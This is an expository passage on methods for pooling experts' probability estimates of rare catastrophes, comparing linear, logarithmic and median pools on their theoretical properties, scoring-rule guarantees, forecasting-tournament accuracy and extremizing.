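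A team that surveys its experts again after a new test result and averages their answers with the old weights is updating before pooling. In the example, it would report 50.0%, whereas updating the original linear pool gives 83.5%. The team can also get 83.5% by reweighting the new answers, which requires the experts' earlier answers and the likelihood ratio K. If the experts share a likelihood, the new weights are proportional to wᵢ × [1 + pᵢ(K − 1)]. If the team kept only the earlier average, it can apply K to that average instead.

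Years without a catastrophe change the weights much more slowly than a dramatic warning does. If the two experts' figures are annual risks and each expert treats the years as independent, one such year lowers the weight of the expert who said 1% from 0.5 to 0.4975. After a hundred such years, that weight would still be 0.27.

### Fixed weights in the logarithmic pool

The same reasoning counts against the logarithmic pool. One expert gave the evidence ten times the probability that the other did, yet each still has half the weight after it appears. If an analyst changed the weights to 0.91 and 0.09, the logarithmic pool of the experts' updated probabilities would be 86.9%, whereas pooling with equal weights before updating gives 50.1%. The pool is externally Bayesian only if the analyst learns nothing from shared evidence about whom to trust. That seems hard to justify when the evidence is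 exactly what one expert had been warning about.

Defenders can reply that a weight in a logarithmic pool is not the chance that an expert is right, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine how it should change. But then the weight's meaning is unclear. Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, quotes Genest and Zidek's remark that "no definite indications can be given concerning the choice or interpretation of the weights".

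Analysts can also learn the weights from data. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, treat the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. They tested the method on a 1978 influenza outbreak at an English boarding school, where 512 of 763 boys fell ill. They pooled two distributions, a narrow one based on earlier studies of how fast influenza spreads and a much wider one. The outbreak was unusually fast, and the average weight on the wide distribution rose from 0.5 to 0.77. The 95% interval for that weight still ran from 0.21 to 0.99, so the right weight remained very uncertain even with data from a whole epidemic. A panel on rare catastrophes would usually have far less data.

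If the analyst revises the experts' weights as evidence changes their credibility, the order matters for the logarithmic pool as well as the linear pool. Pooling first and then updating revises the weights along with the probabilities. Updating the experts first and then pooling gives the same answer only if the analyst uses the revised weights instead of the original ones.

### When the experts do not share a likelihood

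Experts can agree about what evidence means for each specific outcome and still disagree about what it means for the total risk. In the earlier example, the security analyst put 1% on a deliberate release and 0.01% on an accidental one, and the biosafety officer gave the reverse. Suppose an inspection finds a fault that is 20 times as probable if an accidental release will occur as if one will not. The likelihood ratio for a release of any kind is then 1.2 for the analyst and 19.8 for the officer, because they disagree about how much of the risk comes from accidents.

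A committee that had kept only the pooled total of 1.01% would not know which ratio to use. If the experts update first, the logarithmic pool of their totals is 4.7%. Logarithmic pooling over all three outcomes (deliberate, accidental and neither) gives 2.1% in either order, because the experts agree on how probable the evidence is under each outcome. This is one reason to prefer a list of outcomes detailed enough for the experts to agree in this way. But such a list brings back the logarithmic pool's sensitivity to splitting, which had cut the agreed 1.01% to 0.20% before the inspection.

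The condition also has little relevance when each expert has their own data. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) makes this point about statistical models built on separate datasets, where there is no single likelihood to apply before or after pooling.

Dietrich's taxonomy of group Bayesianism covers such cases. It has six conditions, which depend on whether all members learn the evidence, only one does, or any subgroup might, and on whether the group assigns a probability to the evidence itself. No linear pool that draws on more than one expert meets any of them. Logarithmic pools that give every expert some weight meet all three conditions for evidence to which the group assigns a probability. The other three concern outside evidence, such as a radio forecast heard by a group that has probabilities only for the weather itself. If everyone hears the forecast, the condition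 is external Bayesianity and the weights must sum to 1. If only one member hears it, every expert must have a weight of 1, which makes the rule a normalised product of the probabilities, so no rule can meet both conditions.

In the two-expert example, if only one expert sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20, the equally weighted logarithmic pool multiplies the group's odds by the square root of 20, about 4.5. The pooled probability is then 0.45%, whereas full use of the evidence would give 2.0%. Giving each expert a weight of 1 lets this private evidence have its full effect, but if both experts have seen the same evidence, it multiplies the odds by 400. This product rule also starts from equal probabilities, so it would combine 1% and 0.01% into about one in a million.

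Dietrich corrects for this in *Bayesian Group Belief* by dividing out the probability the experts shared before receiving their private evidence. If that evidence is independent given whether the event happens, a shared starting point of 0.1% leads to a combined probability of 0.1%. A starting point of 0.01% leads to 1%, and a starting point of 1% leads to 0.01%. The analyst cannot tell which of these is right from the experts' current answers alone.

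Engineers who track a moving target with several sensors face the same problem, since each sensor has only its own readings. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) describes logarithmic pooling as the typical choice when engineers use a simplified method that doesn't model how the readings depend on one another.

### The conflict with marginalization

The linear pool satisfies marginalization, which means that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result. The logarithmic pool satisfies external Bayesianity. In another paper from 1984, Genest showed that two appealing axioms of group rationality together lead to a consensus that ignores all but one of the opinions. McConway's theorem implies the same for a rule that satisfies both marginalization and external Bayesianity, if the rule also preserves unanimity and accepts any coherent set of probabilities from the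 experts, and there are at least three outcomes.

Under those assumptions the rule must be a linear pool with fixed weights. Suppose at least two experts have positive weight, and one of them gives an event a probability of 1% while everyone else gives it 0.01%. If evidence then favours the event, pooling first has the same effect as moving weight towards the expert at 1%, while updating first leaves the weights unchanged, so the results differ. The two orders always agree only if one expert has all the weight. The pool is then that expert's opinion, which trivially meets every condition.

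Mixing in a fixed historical distribution breaks unanimity but not marginalization, and the order of updating and pooling still matters. If the historical distribution has a fifth of the weight and overwhelming evidence takes every expert to nearly 100%, the pool ends up near 80% when the experts update first, but nearly 100% when their probabilities are pooled first.

Dictatorship is sometimes acceptable, as when the head of an intelligence organisation sees every report while each officer sees only some, an example Elkin and Pettigrew describe. If they all began with the same beliefs, the group can adopt the head's opinion. On most expert panels nobody sees all the evidence, so the analyst has to give up one of the conditions. The conditions don't conflict for a single yes-or-no question that nobody plans to split, because there are no outcomes to merge.

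In 1984, West raised a more general objection to the logarithmic pool, arguing that it is strictly justified only when the experts already agree. According to Carvalho and colleagues, Genest and Zidek traced that conclusion to the assumption that the group's preferences are a function of its members' preferences. Carvalho and colleagues add that in statistical work the person using the pool is usually an independent analyst, whose preferences need not depend on the experts'.

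## What assumptions about experts and errors justify each rule?

The linear pool gives the right probability if exactly one expert has the right model and nobody knows which. The logarithmic pool is a good approximation if all the experts read the same evidence and make random errors on the log-odds scale. The median is the safest choice if a minority of the answers are careless or rest on a misunderstanding. The AI panel's answers of 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 1% and 1% fit all three explanations, so an analyst has to know how the experts reached them before choosing between 0.416% (linear), 0.100% (logarithmic) and 0.05% (median). Elkin and Pettigrew hold that no single pooling strategy works for every occasion.

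### One expert has the right model

Let wᵢ be the chance that expert i is the one with the right model. Then

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(expert i is right) × P(catastrophe if expert i is right) = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

This is a mixture, and its formula is the linear pool. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool on this ground. It considers a case where one expert gives well-calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, the others have nothing to add, and the analyst can't tell which expert is which even after seeing the answers. The last condition fails if an absurdly low answer makes the analyst trust its author less. The weights then depend on the answers, and the simple average no longer follows.

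The weights in a mixture apply to distinct models rather than to individual experts. If D and E both took their 1% from the same published threat model, the five experts on the AI panel represent only four models. Weighting those models equally gives 0.27%, compared with 0.416% when the experts are weighted equally.

A mixture of models also behaves differently over time from a single model with the average risk. Suppose the panel's annual figures stay constant for a century. The average annual risk of 0.416% would add up to a 34% chance of catastrophe, but averaging the five experts' century-long risks gives 27%. For a mixture, 27% is correct, because each safe year makes the sceptics' models more likely to be right. The gap can be much larger for expected lifetimes. If two experts put an institution's annual chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, its expected lifetime is 10 years on one model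 and 1,000 on the other, for an average of 505. A constant annual risk of 5.05%, the linear pool of the two estimates, would give an expected lifetime of about 20 years.

### Everyone reads the same evidence with error

Now suppose there is one correct reading of the evidence, and each expert reports it with an error:

expert's log odds = correct log odds + error

If the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, they cancel out as the panel grows, and the logarithmic pool approaches the correct probability. The linear pool stays too high because overestimates raise an average of probabilities by more than underestimates lower it. For example, if the correct probability is 0.1%, two experts who err by a factor of ten in opposite directions answer 1% and 0.01%, which average 0.505%. With errors as large as the AI panel's spread of 0.85 units, the linear pool of a very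 large panel would approach 6.7 times the correct probability. The median would approach the correct probability, but it would need about 1.6 times as many experts as the logarithmic pool for the same precision.

Even under these assumptions, the logarithmic pool is slightly too low for a small panel. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* proposed a model of this kind and claimed that averaging log odds was exactly correct for it, but withdrew the claim after the post's author pointed out that the rule fails even with one expert, because it treats a noisy answer as exact. The correct log odds could be higher or lower than the reported figure, and the higher values raise the expected probability more than the lower values reduce it. For rare events, and for an analyst with no prior view of the risk, the correction multiplies the logarithmic pool by exp(σ²/2n), where σ is the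 standard deviation of the errors in natural logarithms and n is the number of experts. On the AI panel, this raises the estimate from 0.100% to about 0.15%. With fifty experts and the same spread, it would multiply the pool by only 1.04.

Errors are expected on the log-odds scale, rather than the probability scale, because Bayes' rule adds evidence in log odds. An expert who overrates a test result by a factor of three makes the same error in log odds whether they started at 1% or 0.01%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, accordingly interpret the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence.

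Averaging understates the combined evidence when each expert has seen different evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a separate 100. Pooling their distributions over the bias logarithmically is equivalent to seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, but together they have seen 100 heads in 200. The pool updates in the right direction but gives the evidence only half its proper weight. This is one argument for extremizing, which means multiplying the pooled log odds by a factor above one.

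In a special case, logarithmic pooling recovers the experts' separate evidence in full. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that when experts start from a common prior, the logarithmic pool can match the answer of a Bayesian who learns their opinions, whereas the linear pool can do so only trivially. Pettigrew and Weisberg give the example of a coin tossed twice. One person sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails, so the sequence must be heads then tails. The logarithmic pool over the four possible sequences gives that sequence 100%, because each person has ruled out every sequence that conflicts with what they saw. In their example, the linear pool gives it only a third. But they point out that someone who reports a probability for every sequence has already revealed their evidence, and it would be simpler to ask for it.

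When each expert gives only a single probability, the correct probability may lie outside the range of theirs. For example, a dealer gives one card each to three players from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Two players look at their own cards, and each puts the third player's chance of winning at 50%. A player with the king would have said 0%, so the third player must have the king and is certain to win, but all three pooling rules give 50%.

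### Some answers are careless

Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The linear pool is 1%, which would make tickets a very good investment. The logarithmic pool is about 1 in 20 million, and the median is 1 in 100 million. A commenter offered this case as a counterexample to *Average probabilities, not log odds*, and another replied with a case in which the numbers are the same but the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance that, within a year, someone will catch a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine make a rough calculation from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

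If fewer than half the answers are careless, the median lies within the range of the careful ones, however extreme the others are. This is weak protection on the AI panel because the median can fall at either end of that range. The median of 0.05% would be the highest careful answer if D and E were careless, and the lowest if A and B were, with the other two careful answers both twenty times as high.

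The median also doesn't help when a mistake puts an answer on the wrong side of a gap between the experts' answers. Suppose A had typed "0.01" as a fraction, meaning 1%, and the analyst read it as a percentage. Correcting the error would raise the linear pool from 0.416% to 0.614%, the logarithmic pool from 0.100% to 0.25%, and the median from 0.05% to 1%.

### The dispute over very small probabilities

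Forecasters have debated these rules at length on online forums. Advocates of the geometric mean of odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no event, recommend it as the default because it is externally Bayesian, has done well in comparisons of past forecasts, and makes use of extreme answers. Their typical example is an outsider who says 10% and an insider who says either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases, so it barely reflects what the insider knows. The logarithmic pool is 1.04% if the insider says 1 in 1,000 and 0.33% if the insider says 1 in 10,000.

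*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability need not come from stronger evidence. One person thinks a coin is fair and gives each string of twenty tosses a probability of about 1 in a million. Another gives one particular string 10%. The first person's probability is more extreme, but the second person claims to know something remarkable about the coin. The linear pool for that string is 5%, and the logarithmic pool is 0.03%. Similarly, an expert who gives a catastrophe a probability of 1% may have learned something that moved them far from a default of 0.01%.

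This also limits a simulation that another commenter ran in support of averaging log odds. Simulated experts watched the same stream of evidence, and each stopped at a random time. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched longer. But the forecasts started at 50%, so the more extreme forecasts were also the ones that had moved furthest from the starting point.

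Critics of the logarithmic pool give the example of two surveyors who put the chance that a rented house collapses tonight at 50% and 0.00000000001%. The linear pool is 25%, while the logarithmic pool is about 3 in 10 million. The critics say that nobody should sleep there, because they treat the figures as a mixture with an even chance that each surveyor is right. If the house then stood for ten nights, the chance that the pessimist is right would fall to about one in a thousand, and the risk for the eleventh night would be 0.05%. So a mixture can imply both that tonight is dangerous and that the house will probably stand for a very long time.

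Defenders of log odds reply that neither figure is credible for a real house. Even unsound buildings usually stand for years, so a surveyor who says 50% is probably confused or insincere. They add that in a linear pool of ten, one surveyor with a high estimate keeps the result at or above a tenth of that estimate, however confident the other nine are. The logarithmic pool implies about an 11% chance of collapse within a thousand years, which is at least possible for a building. This reply succeeds against the example, but only by relying on common knowledge about buildings. An analyst with that knowledge would do better to start from the base rate of collapses than to pool the surveyors' numbers, but a catastrophe with no precedent has no such base rate.

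Much therefore depends on how experts arrive at tiny probabilities. If forecasters lose their reputation when something they called nearly impossible happens, a figure of one in ten trillion suggests they have overwhelming evidence. Scientists more often get such figures by reporting the result of a calculation without allowing for the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall probability is at least 1 in 100,000.

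Some advocates of averaging log odds later accepted exceptions. They still prefer the geometric mean when each expert has already weighed the alternatives, but they use the linear pool for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one AI forecast that assumes today's methods will succeed and another that assumes scientists will first emulate human brains. They drop outliers they suspect are badly calibrated, or take the median if they can't tell which ones are. Real cases can be hard to classify. One analyst fitted several distributions to the same data and got extinction risks many orders of magnitude apart. An advocate of log odds recommended the linear pool, arguing that most of the uncertainty came from a possible fat tail and that ruling it out was the priority, but the analyst kept the median.

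A second disagreement concerns decisions. Suppose a project pays 500 if it succeeds and a safe alternative pays 10. Two experts put the chance of success at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool values the project at about 25 and favours it, while the logarithmic pool values it at about 5 and favours the safe alternative. If the second expert lowers their answer to one in a billion, the logarithmic pool rejects the project even when the prize is 500,000. Critics find that absurd when there is an even chance that the first expert is right. Defenders answer that a probability should be the best guess given everything the analyst knows, and that caution or ambition belongs in the values attached to the outcomes. I think they are right about this, but it doesn't support the logarithmic pool if the analyst believes each expert is equally likely to be right, because the best guess is then about 5%.

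### Brier and logarithmic scores

Another way to choose a pooling rule is to decide which errors matter most. A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. Let x be the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no event, two common penalties are

Brier loss = (1 − x)²

log loss = −ln x

Lower is better for both Brier loss and log loss. Both are proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports r expects a Brier loss of q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r². Its derivative with respect to r is 2(r − q), so the minimum is at r = q. Differentiating the expected log loss gives the same minimum.

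The two scores treat small probabilities very differently. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who said 1% and 0.01% get nearly equal Brier losses of 0.980 and 0.9998, but log losses of 4.6 and 9.2. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgment about how different two probabilities are, and argue that the same judgment should guide pooling.

Their result pairs the linear pool with the Brier score and the logarithmic pool with the log score. To see why, define a forecast's exposure as its loss if the event doesn't happen minus its loss if it does. For a forecast of p, the exposures are

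Brier: p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

log: −ln(1 − p) + ln p = ln[p/(1 − p)]

Neyman and Roughgarden's pool is the forecast whose exposure equals the weighted average of the experts' exposures. Under the Brier score, exposure is a linear function of probability, so this is the linear pool. Under the log score, exposure is the log odds, so it is the logarithmic pool.

### What "max-min optimal" means

An analyst could pick an expert at random, using the weights as probabilities, and report that expert's forecast. A pooled forecast improves on this strategy by some amount if the event happens and by some amount if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that their pool is the only max-min optimal forecast, meaning the only one that makes the smaller of these two improvements as large as possible.

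Suppose two equally weighted experts say 10% and 50%, and the analyst faces the log score.

| Forecast | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if not | Smaller improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert (average loss) | 1.498 | 0.399 | – |
| Linear pool, 30% | 1.204 | 0.357 | 0.043 |
| Logarithmic pool, 25% | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.112 |

Under the logarithmic score, the linear pool improves on an expert chosen at random by 0.294 if the event happens and by 0.043 if it doesn't, while the logarithmic pool improves by 0.112 either way. Under the Brier score, the linear pool improves by 0.04 either way, while the logarithmic pool does worse than an expert chosen at random if the event happens.

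The proof for a yes-or-no event is short. The pool has the same exposure as the random expert, so its improvement over that expert is the same whether or not the event happens. No other forecast can score at least as well in both cases, because someone who believed the pooled probability could then report that forecast without expecting a worse score, which a proper scoring rule prevents. That person would also expect the pool to outscore any expert who disagreed with it, so the improvement is positive unless all the experts agree.

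Neyman and Roughgarden also describe the pool as a compromise, the probability that, if correct, would make the experts' forecasts least wrong on average. For the AI panel, that probability is 0.416% when error is measured as expected excess Brier loss and 0.100% when it is measured as expected excess log loss.

An analyst who faces a log score should not always use the logarithmic pool. An analyst who thinks that exactly one member of the AI panel has the right model, and has no idea which, believes that the risk is 0.416%. Reporting 0.416% then gives the best expected score under every proper scoring rule, including the log score. The max-min guarantee is for an analyst who has no such model of the experts. It also treats improvement in the catastrophe case as equally important as improvement in the other case, even though every expert thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

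### Two guarantees for log loss

The linear pool with equal weights never has a log loss more than ln n above that of the best expert, where n is the number of experts. Let p* be the highest probability that any expert gave to what happened. The pool is at least p*/n, the floor described earlier, so

−ln(pool) ≤ −ln(p*/n) = −ln p* + ln n

The logarithmic loss of an equally weighted linear pool of n experts exceeds the best expert's by at most ln n, which is 1.61 for five experts. If the analyst starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes' rule after every outcome, the same bound covers the total loss over a series of questions. This is because the pool's probability for the whole series of outcomes is the average of the experts' probabilities for it, so it is at least 1/n of the highest one.

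The logarithmic pool's log loss never exceeds the weighted average of the experts' losses. Let G be the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for what happened, and H the geometric mean of their probabilities for what did not. The pool is G/(G + H), so

−ln(pool) = −ln G + ln(G + H)

The term −ln G equals the experts' average loss. A geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two arithmetic means add up to 1, so G + H is at most 1 and ln(G + H) is at most zero.

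The linear pool also satisfies this second guarantee, because log loss is convex. The logarithmic pool differs in that it improves on the average by the same amount whatever happens. The AI panel's losses are as follows.

| Forecast | Log loss if catastrophe | Log loss if none |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | 4.605 (D or E) | 0.00010 (A) |
| Experts' average | 6.908 | 0.00418 |
| Linear pool | 5.482 | 0.00417 |
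| Logarithmic pool | 6.905 | 0.00100 |
| Median pool | 7.601 | 0.00050 |

If the catastrophe happens, the linear pool's loss is 0.88 above the best expert's, which is within the limit of 1.61. The logarithmic pool's loss is 2.30 above the best expert's, and the median's is 3.00 above, which is also higher than the experts' average loss. If there is no catastrophe, the order reverses, but the losses differ by only a few thousandths. In both cases the logarithmic pool's loss is 0.0032 below the experts' average, a very small reduction when the catastrophe happens.

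Which pool is better for this panel depends on the risk the panel is trying to estimate, so neither guarantee settles the choice. The linear pool's log loss is 1.42 lower than the logarithmic pool's if the catastrophe happens and 0.0032 higher if it does not. Its expected log loss is therefore lower only when the true annual risk is above about 0.22%.

The logarithmic pool's loss can exceed the best expert's by any amount. If A had answered one in a trillion, the logarithmic pool's loss in a catastrophe would be 10.6, while the linear pool's would still be about 5.5. The guarantee relative to the average still holds but is little help, because A's answer has also raised the experts' average loss to about 10.6. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* uses an example of this type to show that no method of learning weights for the logarithmic pool can succeed against arbitrary forecasts and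 outcomes. The paper restores a guarantee by assuming that the experts are calibrated, so that events to which they give 1% happen 1% of the time. This guarantee also holds if experts understate probabilities by no more than a fixed factor. Nobody can check from their records whether experts on unprecedented catastrophes meet even that weaker condition.

### What a panel organiser could ask

Before pooling, a panel organiser can investigate why experts disagree by asking each one what would have to be true for their answer to be badly wrong, how likely that is, and what the risk would then be. Suppose A's answer of 0.01% assumes that attackers cannot obtain a certain material. A gives that assumption a 95% chance of being right and puts the risk at 1% if it is wrong. A's overall probability is then about 0.06%, six times the original answer. If most of the experts have reported figures that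 hold only within their own models, and the models conflict, the disagreement looks like a mixture. The organiser should also ask which models and reports each expert relied on, so that one threat model does not count twice.

The organiser can ask what base rate each expert started from and what evidence moved them away from it. Pettigrew and Weisberg observe, using coin tosses as an example, that it can be easier to get someone's evidence than to reconstruct it from their opinions. If D and E have seen a test result that the sceptics haven't, the best response is to show it to the sceptics and ask again. If everyone has seen the same material and started from the same base rate, their disagreement is more likely to come from differences in judgment, and averaging log odds becomes more attractive.

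Asking experts the same question twice, some weeks apart and in different words, gives a rough measure of random error. If an expert's repeated answers vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 log-odds units, this error accounts for only about an eighth of the variance on the AI panel, and the rest would have to come from stable differences between the experts. Those differences could still be errors, since someone can misread evidence in the same way every time. A larger share of random error would strengthen the case for the logarithmic pool.

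Careless answers are the easiest to detect. The organiser can ask experts to describe the event in their own words, restate their probability as "1 in N", and compare it with a familiar risk. An expert who answers 1% and then says the event is less likely than a plane crash probably didn't think carefully about the figure. Asking that expert again is better than relying on the median to limit the effect of the mistake.

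The experts may disagree for more than one reason. Suppose A, B and C share one model, D and E share another, and the experts within each group differ only through noise. An analyst could pool logarithmically within each group, which gives 0.02% and 1%, and then pool the two results linearly. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.41%, and weighting them equally gives 0.51%.

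## Which rule has produced more accurate forecasts?

On political and other public questions, the logarithmic pool has scored 3% to 7% better than the linear pool, with the median usually in between. On forecasts by language models, neither pool has scored consistently better. This is weak support for using the logarithmic pool on the AI panel. Few if any of the pooled forecasts in these data sets were below 1%, and the largest set couldn't contain any.

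### Tournaments and forecasting websites

The best-known comparison, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), pooled forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The logarithmic pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median. An extremized logarithmic pool, which multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor above one, did better still. The best-scoring factor was between 1.161 and 3.921.

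Each year the project picked its best 1% of forecasters as "superforecasters". In the second year, 44 of them answered 123 questions, of which 23 resolved yes. The linear pool's Brier loss was 0.132 and the logarithmic pool's was 0.128. A more elaborate rule, which estimates how much of the forecasters' information overlaps, scored 0.123. Forecasting 19%, the overall frequency of yes, on every question would have scored 0.152.

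Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events, provides a larger sample. An analyst pooled the forecasts on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question, and later analysed 330 more recent questions separately. Lower is better on both scores.

| Forecasts | Score | Linear | Logarithmic | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 123 questions | Brier | 0.132 | 0.128 | – |
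| Metaculus, 847 questions, equal weights | Brier | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| | Log loss | 0.438 | 0.409 | 0.417 |
| Metaculus, 847 questions, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.121 |
| | Log loss | 0.392 | 0.370 | 0.380 |
| Metaculus, 330 recent questions, recent forecasts weighted more | Brier | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.091 |
| | Log loss | 0.310 | 0.290 | 0.294 |

The logarithmic pool was the most accurate in every row, though on the recent questions it beat the median only very slightly. Giving more weight to recent forecasts cut the logarithmic pool's Brier loss by 0.014, more than the reduction of 0.006 to 0.008 from switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool.

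The geometric mean of the probabilities, without normalising, did slightly better on the 847 questions, with a Brier loss of 0.114 using the recency weights. Metaculus forecasters had tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and this rule always lowers the pooled probability. It did worse when another analyst restated every question in the negative, and its lead disappeared in later data. So a rule can win a comparison because it happens to offset a bias in one group of forecasters.

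The logarithmic pool may have scored better because it usually gives probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the linear pool does, which helps when a crowd's forecasts are too cautious. If three forecasters say 60%, 80% and 95%, the linear pool is 78% and the logarithmic pool is 83%. This would be a reason to move cautious forecasts towards 0% or 100%, but it wouldn't show that one very low forecast should have as much influence as the logarithmic pool gives it.

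The rules' forecasts could also differ only slightly. In a simulation of panels of ten whose answers mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools typically differed by no more than three percentage points. Seaver found the two pools about equally accurate in a 1978 experiment in which eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, with probabilities between 5% and 95%.

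### Pools of forecasts by language models

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had a language-model system research each question ten times independently, then pooled the ten forecasts. A single forecast had a Brier loss of 0.1182, compared with 0.1140 for the linear pool, 0.1138 for the median, and 0.1142 for a mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts. Pooling clearly helped, but the choice among these three rules hardly mattered.

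They also tested extremizing with a factor of √3, about 1.73, which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in 2022. It improved the linear pool's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The logarithmic pool with the same factor scored 0.1085, slightly worse than the linear pool. This is weak evidence that the logarithmic pool does better on human forecasts largely because it produces more extreme probabilities. The evidence is weak because ten runs of one system disagree for different reasons than ten people do.

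*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly searches the web and revises its probability, likewise reports that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities.

### Expert estimates of physical quantities

When experts estimate quantities such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, their answers can differ by many orders of magnitude. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 quantities whose true values were known. Each expert gave a median and a 90% range. Cooke measured the error of an estimate f of a true value r as |f − r|/r and averaged it over the quantities.

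Taking the arithmetic average of the experts' medians gave a mean error of about 23,000 times the true value, hardly better than picking an expert at random. In an earlier analysis of 49 panels, some of them smaller, the same method had a mean error of 1,472. When Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result, the error fell to 3.8. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2.

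An arithmetic average of point estimates can go very wrong when one of them is far too high. But the error measure exaggerates this problem, because an underestimate can never have an error above 1, while an overestimate can have an error of any size. A forecaster who answered zero to every question would score 1 and beat every method Cooke compared. The comparison also leaves out geometric means, so it does not show how the logarithmic pool would rank.

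The method with an error of 3.8 is a linear pool, because it gives each possible value the average of the probabilities that the experts assigned to it. Averaging medians means averaging the values themselves, so a bad result for that method doesn't count against the linear pool either.

### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Even if every expert is calibrated, so that events given 20% happen 20% of the time, their linear pool is underconfident, as Hora showed in 2004 and Ranjan and Gneiting in 2010. The argument is short. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let P be the linear pool, and let E stand for the average over many questions. Calibration means that E[pᵢY] = E[pᵢ²] for each expert, so

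E[PY] = Σ wᵢE[pᵢY] = Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²] > E[P²]

The last step holds whenever the experts sometimes disagree, because an average of squares then exceeds the square of the average. Calibration also makes the average of each expert's forecasts equal to the base rate b, the overall frequency of the event. Subtracting b² from both ends gives

Cov(P, Y) > Var(P)

The least-squares line for predicting outcomes from pooled forecasts has slope Cov(P, Y)/Var(P), which is above one, and passes through the point where the forecast and the frequency both equal the base rate b. Events therefore tend to happen more often than the pooled forecast implies when it is above the base rate, and less often when it is below.

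*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for underconfident pools. First, random errors push an average of probabilities towards 50%, because an estimate near 0% or 100% has more room to err towards the middle than towards the extreme. This distorts the linear pool but not the median, and arguably not the average of log odds. Second, each forecaster hedges because they lack information that others may have, which affects all three rules. Pooled forecasts need less correction when the forecasters share their information, and the Good Judgment Project found that those from teams of superforecasters often needed little or none.

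Alur and colleagues found that their language model system hedged its forecasts towards 50%, for example answering 60% when 85% would have been right. They suspect the cause is the training on human feedback that developers use to make models helpful. Extremizing helped most when the original forecasts were between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%.

### Extremizing a rare risk

Extremizing moves a pooled forecast away from some starting point. If L is the pooled log odds, L₀ the log odds of the starting point, and d the factor, then

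extremized log odds = L₀ + d × (L − L₀)

Most applications use a starting point of 50%, where L₀ is zero and the formula reduces to multiplying by d. This does little harm if about half the questions resolve yes, but it can push forecasts of rare events the wrong way.

Suppose a catastrophe has a base rate of 0.1%, and two analysts each receive a separate warning that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each analyst calculates a probability of 1%, so all three rules return 1%. If the warnings are independent given the outcome, their combined likelihood ratio is 100, and the correct probability is 9.1%. Extremizing from the base rate with a factor of 2 also gives 9.1%. Extremizing from 50% with the same factor gives 0.01%, which is below the base rate even though both warnings make the catastrophe more likely.

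Satopää (2015) therefore argues that weighted averages need a systematic correction away from the marginal mean, which is the base rate for a yes-or-no event. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on a related pooling method, also describes the correction as a move directly away from a prior probability. The table shows how the AI panel's logarithmic pool of 0.100% changes under different starting points. The first and last factors are the ends of the range Satopää and colleagues reported.

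| Starting point | Factor 1.161 | Factor 1.73 | Factor 3.921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.033% | 0.0006% | 2 in a trillion |
| 1% | 0.069% | 0.019% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 0.54% | 46% |

None of the five experts gave an answer near 2 in a trillion or near 46%. Multiplying log odds by 1.73 has an effect that seems modest in the middle of the probability scale but is enormous near the ends. It takes 30% to 19%, but it takes 0.1% to about 6 in a million. The fit to geopolitical questions did not test the factor on probabilities that extreme.

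As with Dietrich's correction for private evidence, whether the estimated risk goes up or down depends on the starting point, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no observed base rate from which to choose one.

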